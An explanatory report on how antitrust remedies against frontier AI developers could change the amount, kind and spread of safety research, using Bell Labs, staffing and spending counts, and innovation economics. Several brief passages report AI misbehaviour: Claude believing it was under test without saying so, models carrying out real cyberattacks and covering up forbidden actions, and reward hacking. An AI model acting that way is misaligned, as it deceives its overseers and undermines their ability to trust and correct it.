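# How antitrust remedies against frontier AI developers could change the supply of safety research

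## Antitrust remedies and the safety research they could affect

Antitrust law, known as competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids a firm from winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out its rivals. When a court finds that a firm has done this, it orders a remedy, which may split the firm up, make it share its technology or restrict the deals it can sign. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also do a large part of the research on making such models safe. A remedy against one of them would also affect that research, whether or not the judge intended it to, and could increase or reduce the supply.

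### From liability to remedy

A monopolisation case in the United States has two stages. Size alone is legal, so at the liability stage the government or another plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. Google relied on this distinction in October 2026, in its appeal against a finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," the company argued, as MediaPost reported in *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

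A judge decides on remedies only after a firm has been found liable, and a plaintiff can win on liability but get a weaker remedy than it wanted. In the Google search case, enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the finding against Google but reverse the judge's decision to let it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Disputes can also continue after the order is issued. Google has since complained to the trial court that enforcers want measures well beyond what the order envisaged, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Forecasts of a case against an AI developer should therefore give separate probabilities for a finding of liability, for a particular remedy being ordered, and for that order surviving appeal.

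Many cases settle before that point. A settlement that a court enters as a binding order is called a consent decree. The orders that reshaped the American telephone monopoly in 1956 and the 1980s were both consent decrees. In a consent decree, the parties can agree to terms that a judge might have no power to impose on an unwilling defendant.

In its 2001 Microsoft ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington drew on older Supreme Court cases to say that an antitrust remedy should end the illegal monopoly, take away what the firm gained by breaking the law, and prevent practices likely to bring the monopoly back. The court also threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, and told the trial judge to consider how strong the causal link was between the illegal conduct and the company's market power before ordering anything so drastic again. Citing illegal gains, the states suing Google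 have asked for a ban on Google paying to be the default search engine on phones. Without a ban, they told the appeals court, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Those aims do not include research. A judge cannot make a developer pay for safety work simply because the public would benefit, since the order has to cure a harm to competition. But if several orders would cure the same harm, a judge can choose the one that does less damage elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, a research project on remedies for AI laboratories, takes this approach to defence. The institute holds that antitrust law is the wrong tool for pursuing national security, but warns that a remedy could disrupt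 systems or oversight on which security depends. A remedy could likewise disrupt safety research, even though a judge cannot order one simply to promote that research.

The orders themselves fall into three kinds:

- **Structural remedies** separate or sell parts of a firm. The 1984 breakup of the telephone monopoly, which split off its local companies, is the standard example.
- **Conduct remedies** leave the firm whole and tell it what it must or must not do. In September 2026 a federal judge in Virginia refused to break up Google's advertising technology business and instead limited its ability to favour itself over rivals, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.
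- **Compulsory licensing** lets others use a firm's patents or technology, free or at a set price. The telephone monopoly had to open its patents in this way under the 1956 decree.

The boundaries between these types of remedy are blurred. An order to share data with rivals counts as a conduct remedy under this scheme, though its economic effect can be close to that of a licence. In AI, a structural remedy might force a technology group to sell its AI laboratory, a conduct remedy might ban an exclusive contract with a cloud company, and a licence might give others access to a model or the tools for testing it.

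### Who owns the frontier developers

The effect of any of these orders depends on how a developer is funded. As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no parent company and raised money from outside investors, including the large cloud computing companies. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and Elon Musk's xAI were each part of a larger firm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amazon holds 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, while the seven co-founders keep control through a special class of stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on computing power from Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion on computing power from Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it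 uses it. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon and Google also sell competing models. Anthropic told investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

OpenAI has a different structure, though it involves some of the same companies. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can replace directors at any time. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Those percentages are out of date because the company raised $122 billion in spring 2026, including pledges of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from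 the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Most of Amazon's pledge was conditional at first. By the end of July Amazon had paid in full and held about 5%, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, without settling on a date, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

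So neither company is fully independent. Amazon has large stakes in both, and Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in both. An order that made a cloud company sell its AI holdings, or barred it from buying more, could hurt both developers' finances even though neither was the defendant.

Whether those ties harm competition is disputed. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into them as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in November 2026 that the platforms' stakes in developers create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees a sensible division of labour in which the platforms provide capital and computing and the developers provide expertise. Barnett argues that no single platform can easily close off the market because most developers deal with several. Anthropic's contracts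 offer some support for both views. Anthropic buys from two rival suppliers, which fits Barnett's account, but it has also committed to pay more than $230 billion to companies that compete with it. Barnett's evidence stops at the end of 2025 and does not cover obligations on that scale. On either view, the platforms' money helps pay for the developers' work, including safety research, and a remedy aimed at the ties would put some of that money at risk.

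AI laboratories inside larger firms are exposed to antitrust remedies against their parent companies. A court order that cut Google's income from search or advertising would reduce the money Google has to fund DeepMind, even if the order didn't mention AI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has a less established business to draw on. O'Brien reported that by June 2026 it was pitching itself to stock-market investors as an AI-focused space company.

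Google is the only frontier developer now under US monopolisation remedies. One order covers its advertising technology and another covers search. Both sides have appealed the search order, as Law360 reported in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Neither finding of liability concerned AI models, and no US court has imposed such a remedy on OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

### What the supply of safety research means

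Safety research is work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend) and interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings). Some of this work is also product development. For example, a method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. A firm under financial pressure will probably cut that sort of research last.

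It is tempting to ask whether a remedy would raise or lower "safety research" as if that were one quantity. Three separate things can change:

- **Amount** is how much work gets done, counted in researchers, money or computing time.
- **Kind** is what the work is about, such as interpretability as against routine testing before a product launch.
- **Spread** is how many organisations can use the results.

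An antitrust remedy could reduce the amount of safety research a developer does while giving more organisations access to its tools. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers and a set of interpretability tools that it keeps to itself. A court orders it to license the tools free of charge, and 30 other organisations adopt them. Because the tools no longer give the developer an edge over its rivals, it cuts the team to 80. The firm now does a fifth less safety research, but 31 organisations have the tools instead of one. The kind of research may also change if the remaining 80 researchers turn to projects that a licence would not cover.

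In economists' terms, the licence lowered appropriability, the share of a finding's value that the firm which paid for it can keep, and raised spillover, the benefit that goes to everyone else. Whether that trade was a good one depends on facts that the head counts leave out, chiefly how well the 30 newcomers use the tools and whether they add research of their own. It is better for a forecast to report the three parts separately, because netting them into a single score hides that judgement.

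### Why Bell Labs, and how far the comparison goes

No court has yet broken up a frontier developer or made one license its models, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The usual comparison is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. The economists Schnitzer and Watzinger call it one of the most productive industrial laboratories of all time. It produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and its work earned nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. Its parent company was subjected to compulsory licensing in 1956 and broken up in 1984, so Bell Labs offers evidence on two of the three kinds of remedy.

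The Bell System, the telephone monopoly whose holding company was AT&T, employed more than a million people before its breakup. The Bell Operating Companies ran the local networks and had over 85% of local telephone service. AT&T Long Lines had over 85% of long-distance service, Western Electric made the equipment and held 82% of that market, and Bell Labs did the research and development. Rivals that wanted to sell telephones or long-distance calls could reach customers only through the local networks. The Justice Department sued in 1974, accusing Bell of using this bottleneck to keep rivals out. The case ended with the local companies separating from AT&T on 1 January 1984. They became seven regional firms, which jointly owned a new research company, Bellcore, while AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

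The biggest difference between Bell and frontier AI developers is how they fund research. Bell was a regulated monopoly. State and federal regulators set its prices to cover its costs and allow a return on its investment, and most customers had no other provider. Its revenue was close to guaranteed, although regulators could refuse a price rise. Frontier developers lack that security because they compete with one another for customers, and the independent ones also depend on investors' continued confidence. Bell could pay for research with a distant payoff out of telephone bills, but a developer with fixed computing bills and nervous shareholders might cut such research within months of a damaging order. The Bell record may therefore understate how fast a remedy could change spending on AI safety. On the other hand, a developer that already faces strong competition has less monopoly profit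 for a court to take away.

The theory behind the breakup may not apply to AI either. Schnitzer and Watzinger argue that the breakup helped innovation because it freed an essential facility, the local network, and because competitors were ready to enter once they could reach customers. They argue that any lesson for today's technology firms depends on the same two conditions. The closest equivalent in AI to the local telephone network is probably large-scale computing power, which Anthropic, for one, buys from at least two suppliers.

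A third gap is that economists have judged the Bell remedies mostly by counting patents and patent citations, while safety researchers tend to produce papers, software and internal test results, much of which nobody patents. Even a solid finding about Bell's patents therefore provides little direct evidence about interpretability research. The comparison is still useful because it shows who paid for the research, who could use it, and what changed when a court intervened.

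Those differences suggest an order of work for anyone forecasting or drafting a remedy. The first step is to measure the existing supply of safety research, and the second is to find out what pays for it. The next steps are to assess what conclusions the historical evidence can support and to forecast how each remedy would change the amount, kind and spread of the research. Drafting the terms comes last.

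## Measuring the safety research that exists before a remedy

A forecast that an order will cut a developer's safety research by a fifth is of little use without a measure of how much the developer does now. Outsiders have six partial measures: staff, spending, computing power, papers, released tools and models, and the access that developers give to outside researchers. The first three mostly describe the amount of research. Papers are the best public guide to what kind of research it is, while released tools and outside access show how far it spreads. Patents, the usual measure in studies of Bell, miss most of this work. A developer can inflate any of the six measures by relabelling other work as safety research, so each needs a written definition.

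### Staff

The fullest public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online survey of organisations in the field. It lists 604 full-time-equivalent staff doing technical safety work at organisations active in 2025, about twice the author's estimate for 2022. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic has 40 technical staff on the list, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Sorting all 604 by type of employer gives this picture:

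| Employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 259 | 43% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% |
| Frontier developers | 90 | 15% |
| Start-ups | 73 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

Nearly all the government staff work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The nonprofit figure includes staff at training programmes, who mostly help other people do research.

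These numbers are rough because the author made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Several readers thought the figures for developers were too low, and one put DeepMind's team above 40. Another noticed that the author's revisions had consistently raised the counts for past years, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half times the current count, or even double it. The list includes only one Chinese group.

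A second count, from March 2026, is far higher for the developers. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), counted about 373 people working on AI safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to an anonymous summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three. The summary cautions that Olson's count does not define "safety role".

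The figure of 200 for OpenAI is 13 times its 2025 figure, while the remaining 170 or so for Anthropic and DeepMind together is less than two and a half times theirs. Hiring could explain part of the increase, but the size of the gap at OpenAI probably means that the wider count included other jobs, such as policy work or the safeguards on consumer products.

A forecast depends heavily on which count of the developers' safety staff it uses. The developers employ 15% of the technical field if they have 90 safety staff, and 42% if they have 373 and the number of people employed elsewhere stays the same. An order that made every developer cut its safety staff by a fifth would remove 3% of the field under the narrower definition of safety staff and 8% under the broader one. The 42% is probably too high, because the broader definition would also add people at universities and start-ups.

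Team names are a poor guide to who belongs in the count. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team that studies the risks of AI models also works on the "ideal persona" for Claude, which is partly product design. The company's red team, which stress-tests models, does a still broader range of work, and its *Frontier Red Team* page features projects on software verification and the origins of a set of cryptographic curves. A count by team would include all of this work, though only some of it is safety research. A firm could also raise its count by moving more product staff into such teams. A better rule is to count people who spend more than half their time on named projects that fit the definition.

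Job advertisements are a useful cross-check because they show where a firm plans to grow. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. A company that is hiring salespeople quickly can add safety researchers even as their share of its workforce falls, which is a reason to record their number as well as their share.

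Any count also goes out of date, even without a court order. According to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, a former OpenAI researcher said in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) had left. A baseline taken a few months earlier would have been badly wrong by that autumn.

### Spending and computing power

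Spending would be a better measure than staff because it also covers equipment, outside grants and computing, but the public figures are weak. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, puts worldwide spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion on making AI more capable. It gives the ratio as 100 or 150 to one, though its totals imply roughly 80 to 140. Another estimate on the same wiki puts safety spending at about $500 million.

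Dividing the main estimate by the 1,100 technical and policy staff in the 2025 survey gives $640,000 to $1.1 million per person. That would be a lot for a nonprofit but is believable for a developer that pays high salaries and runs large experiments. So the estimate and the survey are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

Company accounts rarely show how much a firm spends on safety, since firms don't have to report it separately. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, found a figure of £1.3 billion for all of DeepMind's spending in 2024, but this left out most of the real cost, including the computing for Google's Gemini models. A forecaster therefore can't treat a percentage of published spending as the safety budget.

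Computing power may be the most revealing input to measure, because safety researchers need a share of the same chips that train and run products. It also captures work that a headcount misses. For example, Anthropic's interpretability researchers have tested AI agents that investigate a misaligned model from start to finish, which relies more on chips than on staff. But only the developer has the logs of computing use, and they are easy to misread. Most of the training after a model's first, general stage makes the model both more useful and better behaved, so a firm could label an entire training run "safety" and multiply its reported safety computing without doing any new research. A cleaner measure would count only experiments that the firm would not have run to build the product.

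A baseline should record what researchers received and list pledges in a separate column, because pledges can't substitute for either measure. OpenAI, for example, formed its superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, but Lazzaro (2024) reported that the team never got the resources the company had promised it.

### Papers, and what developers hold back

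Publications are easy to count and show what researchers are working on. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke used a language model to classify them from their titles as safety, capabilities or other work. The safety share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind. The differences between companies were less certain, because the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

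The apparent fall at Anthropic is weak evidence that the company did less safety research. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program did not search. Finke also suggests that the product side of the company may have begun to publish more. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share whatever its safety team does. Another reader made the more basic objection that the laboratories publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Because so much of that research is missing from the total, safety's share of publications can't be read as its share of effort.

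A developer could also inflate a count based on titles by splitting one paper into three, or by putting "safety" in the title of a paper on reliability. For a later version, Finke proposes reading the papers and weighting them by number of authors, which would make both tactics less effective.

The research that laboratories withhold is harder to measure. Finke relays reports from safety researchers at DeepMind that they have more difficulty than their peers elsewhere getting resources or permission to publish. These reports are second-hand, and nobody has measured the difference. According to one of Finke's readers, laboratories still publish commercially useful safety work fairly often but seldom publish research that would improve a frontier model. Interpretability research can belong to either category, because a method that explains why a model fails may also help to train a better one.

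Disclosure has widened in some areas. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use, which a company might once have kept private. A baseline could measure such changes directly if the developer listed its completed safety projects, with each one's end date and publication date, if any. The list would show the proportion published and the usual delay. Without it, an observer can't tell whether a drop in papers means less research or more secrecy, which have very different consequences for an antitrust remedy.

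### Released tools and access for outsiders

Released code lets other people use a method that a paper only describes. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a good example. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to turn those numbers into a written description, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt numbers, the more information the description must have carried.

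Anthropic used the method in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The company then released the training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore study and improve the method, but they can't repeat the audit, because that requires Claude's activations.

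Other releases follow the same pattern. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens, an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. They released the code, ready-made lenses and an online demonstration that runs on an open model. In November 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, published an online atlas of neurons alongside its paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed.

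Releases are easy to count, but a firm could inflate the number by publishing ten small tools for outdated models while withholding the most important one. It is more useful to record which models each tool works on, whether anyone maintains it and how many outside groups have built on it.

Some research requires more access than a download provides. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, secure on-site working, disputes and publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a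 task instead of doing it.

A simple count would record that four organisations have access under the scheme, up from none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but argued that it falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The count and the criticism are both accurate, so the baseline should also record how many weeks each assessor gets, which systems they can examine and whether the developer can stop or delay publication.

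Data can be a form of access too. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists a dataset on how people use Claude, which the company released for independent researchers to study. The dataset is valuable for research on how AI affects users but does not help with research on the model's internal workings, so access to usage data and access to model internals should be recorded separately.

### How concentrated the work is

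Measured by staff, safety research is fairly spread out. The five largest employers in the 2025 survey have 30% of the technical staff, and only two of the five are frontier developers. Interpretability is more concentrated. The organisations classified under it have about 122 staff, 69 of them at Anthropic and Goodfire. The interpretability figures are approximate because the survey gives each organisation a single label. All 40 Anthropic staff in the survey count as interpretability researchers, while DeepMind's interpretability team is counted under another heading.

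Changes in ownership could concentrate the field further. Anthropic already backs Goodfire. OpenAI explored buying the start-up for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Based on the 2025 figures, such a purchase would move 29 people from the start-up row of the table to the frontier-developer row. The total would not change, but one developer would gain control over who could use their work.

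Access to frontier models matters more than headcount in judging which safety research outsiders could replace. Much interpretability research doesn't need a frontier model, even when a frontier developer pays for it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) was written under an Anthropic fellowship, but its experiments used open models. Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose individual neurons, and found that these usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained for the task. Goodfire had published its own work on neurons 13 days earlier, so others would probably have done much of the same work if Anthropic had dropped the project.

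Some safety research, such as auditing an unreleased model or investigating why a company's own agent misbehaved, requires the model's activations, training history or internal logs, which only the developer can supply. If an order led Anthropic to cut ten people, the loss to the field would depend heavily on whether their work required such materials. A baseline should therefore count staff whose work needs frontier access separately from other staff.

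### A change of direction without a court order

The kind of safety research a developer does can change quickly for reasons unrelated to competition law. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

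Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they do write catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently. Claude and other systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

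DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Reverse engineering was a large part of the field. The 2025 survey by Arb Research, in its chapter *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 9 on extracting a model's hidden knowledge and 11 on detecting lies. Its entry on *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people worked on the topic full-time.

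The baseline needs at least two years of figures from before the remedy, and the same figures for developers outside the case. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the remedy changes that were already under way. For example, Google's team shifted towards short-term work while the company was fighting the search case, but Anthropic, which faced no such case, then made much the same shift. The litigation is a less likely cause than what both teams learned about the methods and the models.

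### A baseline for an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Alder has 5,000 employees and faces a monopolisation suit. An economist with access to its records might draw up this baseline. All the numbers are invented, including the error margins, which illustrate how uncertain estimates from each source might be.

| Measure | Baseline | Source | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety staff (over half their time on safety research) | 120 | Payroll, checked by interviews | 15% either way |
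| Wider safety staff (adds policy, product safeguards and model persona) | 300 | Organisation chart | 30% either way |
| Core staff whose work needs frontier access | 70 | Project list | 10 people either way |
| Core staff on work with a payoff more than 18 months away | 36 (30%) | Project list, sorted by two readers | 10 percentage points either way |
| Safety spending, without computing | $90 million a year | Internal accounts | 20% either way |
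| Computing for safety experiments | 2% of chip hours | Usage logs | Could be 1% or 4% |
| Safety papers and long posts | 40 a year | All company sites and preprints, read by hand | Small for the count, large for importance |
| Completed safety projects published within a year | 60% | Project list with dates | Depends on the firm listing failed projects |
| Maintained public tools | 5, none usable on Alder's best model | Code repositories | Small for the count, outside use unknown |
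| Outside assessors on site | 60 person-weeks a year | Contracts | Small for time, large for depth of access |

Changes in the number of core staff are easier to measure than the number itself. Much of the 15% error in a single count comes from deciding whom to include. If the economist applies the same rules a year later, most of that error recurs and cancels out, so the comparison may be accurate to within about 5%.

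Suppose a court issues an order and, a year later, Alder has 126 core safety staff, up 5% from 120. The order's apparent effect depends on how fast the team would have grown without it. At its earlier rate of 20% a year, the team would have reached 144, so the order seems to have left it 18 people short. But safety teams at rival developers grew by only 10% over the same year. At that rate Alder would have reached 132, and the shortfall is six people, roughly the error in the recount. The economist could rule out a collapse but could not say whether the order affected staff numbers at all.

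The economist can use the wider count to detect relabelling. If Alder moved 25 people from its persona team to its alignment team without changing their work, its own figure for core staff would rise from 126 to 151, but the wider count would stay the same because it already included those 25. The economist would see the difference and know to check the project list.

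## Finding out what pays for safety research

A baseline like Alder's shows how many people do safety research, but not why the company pays them. An antitrust order can change a firm's income, its market share and its lead over rivals, and how these changes affect safety research depends on why the firm funds it. A firm may keep funding research that wins customers even after it loses market share. Research that a founder funds out of conviction may continue through almost any change except the founder's departure or a lack of cash.

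### Why a profit-seeking firm pays

Developers' simplest motive for funding safety research is self-protection. They use their own models to write code and run experiments, so they are often the first to suffer when a model deletes files or leaks secrets. Safety research also helps them sell their models. A bank won't let an AI agent move money until it trusts the agent to follow instructions, and developers earn that trust partly through safety research.

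*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three OpenAI researchers, adds reputation and the law. Customers who learn that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy elsewhere, and accidents lead to lawsuits and new rules. But the paper argues that these incentives are weaker in AI than in older industries. Buyers can't inspect a neural network, and developers may overestimate how safe their own systems are. Many of the people harmed aren't customers. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting crime, for example, the accused suffer. And no firm can pay for more damage than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms.

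Some of this has changed since 2019, when hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report on them. These developers would have to keep paying for that work after a breakup, whatever happened to their profits.

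Recruitment and conviction also motivate safety research, but their effect is harder to estimate in dollars. Askell and her co-authors observe that technology workers care a great deal about the social effects of their work, and skilled researchers can choose their employer. Founders and managers may care too. They treat a company that thinks only of profit as a worst case, not a realistic description. But conviction can sustain safety research only if the people who hold it control the company, as Anthropic's co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation control theirs. A remedy that changed who controlled a developer could therefore end some safety research even if the firm lost no money.

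### Does competition make firms innovate?

Economists have argued for more than eighty years about how competition affects innovation. Their work is relevant because safety research is a kind of innovation, though nearly all their evidence concerns patents and productivity.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because it already earns much of the profit an innovation would bring. If a monopolist earns 50 a year and a better product would raise that to 70, it gains 20. A newcomer that earns nothing now and would take over the whole market with the same product gains 70. Economists call this the replacement effect. It suggests that a dominant AI developer whose customers would stay anyway has little to gain by offering them a safer model.

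Joseph Schumpeter had made the case for large firms twenty years earlier, noting that much of the visible progress of his time had come from them. A large firm can apply an improvement to more sales, and the prospect of some market power makes the expense worthwhile. Bell, which paid for its laboratory out of telephone bills, is an extreme example. Schumpeter also thought that large firms could finance research more easily. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, a review of the debate for antitrust policy, considers that argument much weaker now that venture capital is plentiful. OpenAI's funding round of spring 2026 supports both views, because the money came from outside investors but Amazon and Nvidia pledged most of it.

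Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence that Arrow and Schumpeter could each be right at different levels of competition. They matched 311 companies listed in London to their American patents from 1973 to 1994, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition by profit margins, treating thinner margins as a sign of stronger competition. Innovation rose with competition until margins narrowed to about 5%, then fell. To check that competition was the cause, they used changes in competition that came from policies adopted for other reasons, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found much the same pattern.

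In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are. When two firms have similar technology, competition reduces the profits of whichever one fails to innovate, so both have a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that lags far behind earns little in any case, so competition mainly reduces the profit it would make after catching up, and it tries less hard. As competition increases, industries spend more time with a clear leader and a discouraged laggard, and innovation falls.

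Later studies disagree about the curve. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reports that researchers found an inverted U in France and Switzerland, among other countries, but a negative relationship in American data and a positive one in Spanish data. Griffith, who helped propose the curve in 2005, and Van Reenen judge that it has held up reasonably well and that the average relationship is more positive than negative.

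Shapiro is less convinced, because the 2005 study sorted firms into 17 broad industries, which are far larger than the markets that antitrust courts consider. He also objects that much of the theory equates "more competition" with more imitation. A breakup changes the number of rivals, while a compulsory licence changes how quickly they can copy, so no single curve can forecast the effects of both remedies.

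Shapiro offers three principles instead. Contestability means a firm innovates more when offering customers better value would win or protect profitable sales. Appropriability means it innovates more when it can keep more of the benefit. The third, synergies, concerns ability, because firms innovate better when they can combine resources that work well together. In safety research, these would include skilled staff, large amounts of computing power and access to a frontier model's internal workings.

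He expresses the incentive as a short formula. Let X be the number of units a firm would sell without the innovation and M its profit on each, and let ΔX and ΔM be the increases that the innovation brings. The extra profit is then

X × ΔM + M × ΔX + ΔM × ΔX

Suppose a developer has 100 subscriptions and makes $2 on each. A safer model would let it charge $0.50 more and win 20 new subscribers. It would gain $50 from the higher price on existing subscriptions, $40 from new subscriptions at the old margin, and $10 from the higher price on those new subscriptions, so safety is worth $100. If customers can't easily switch supplier, the developer doesn't win the 20 new subscribers and safety is worth only $50. If rivals can copy the method at once, the whole gain may vanish. An order that makes switching easier therefore raises the reward for safety that customers can see, while an order to share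 the method lowers it.

Shapiro cites a study of Korean manufacturing, Lee (2005), which found that more concentrated industries did more research where firms could keep little of the value of their findings. Where firms could keep more of it, concentration was associated with less research or with an inverted-U relationship. The first result may apply especially well to safety research, since a firm keeps little of the value of a safety method that anyone can copy from a paper. A dominant firm might therefore do more of this research than several small ones, even if competition is good for innovation in general. One study of Korean manufacturing is weak evidence for that, but the decision rule below uses the same logic.

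### A race in which safety costs speed

Arrow and Schumpeter both considered innovations that make a product cheaper or better, whereas race models start from precautions that slow a developer down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known race model.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's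 success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each wins 1/n of the time. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, it wins slightly more often, but it also runs more risk in the races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

safety level = µ ÷ (n × enmity)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower the safety level because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. A high µ raises it, since skipping precautions then does little to close a gap in capability.

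With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Public knowledge of capabilities makes matters worse in this example. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is few when the second team is close behind.

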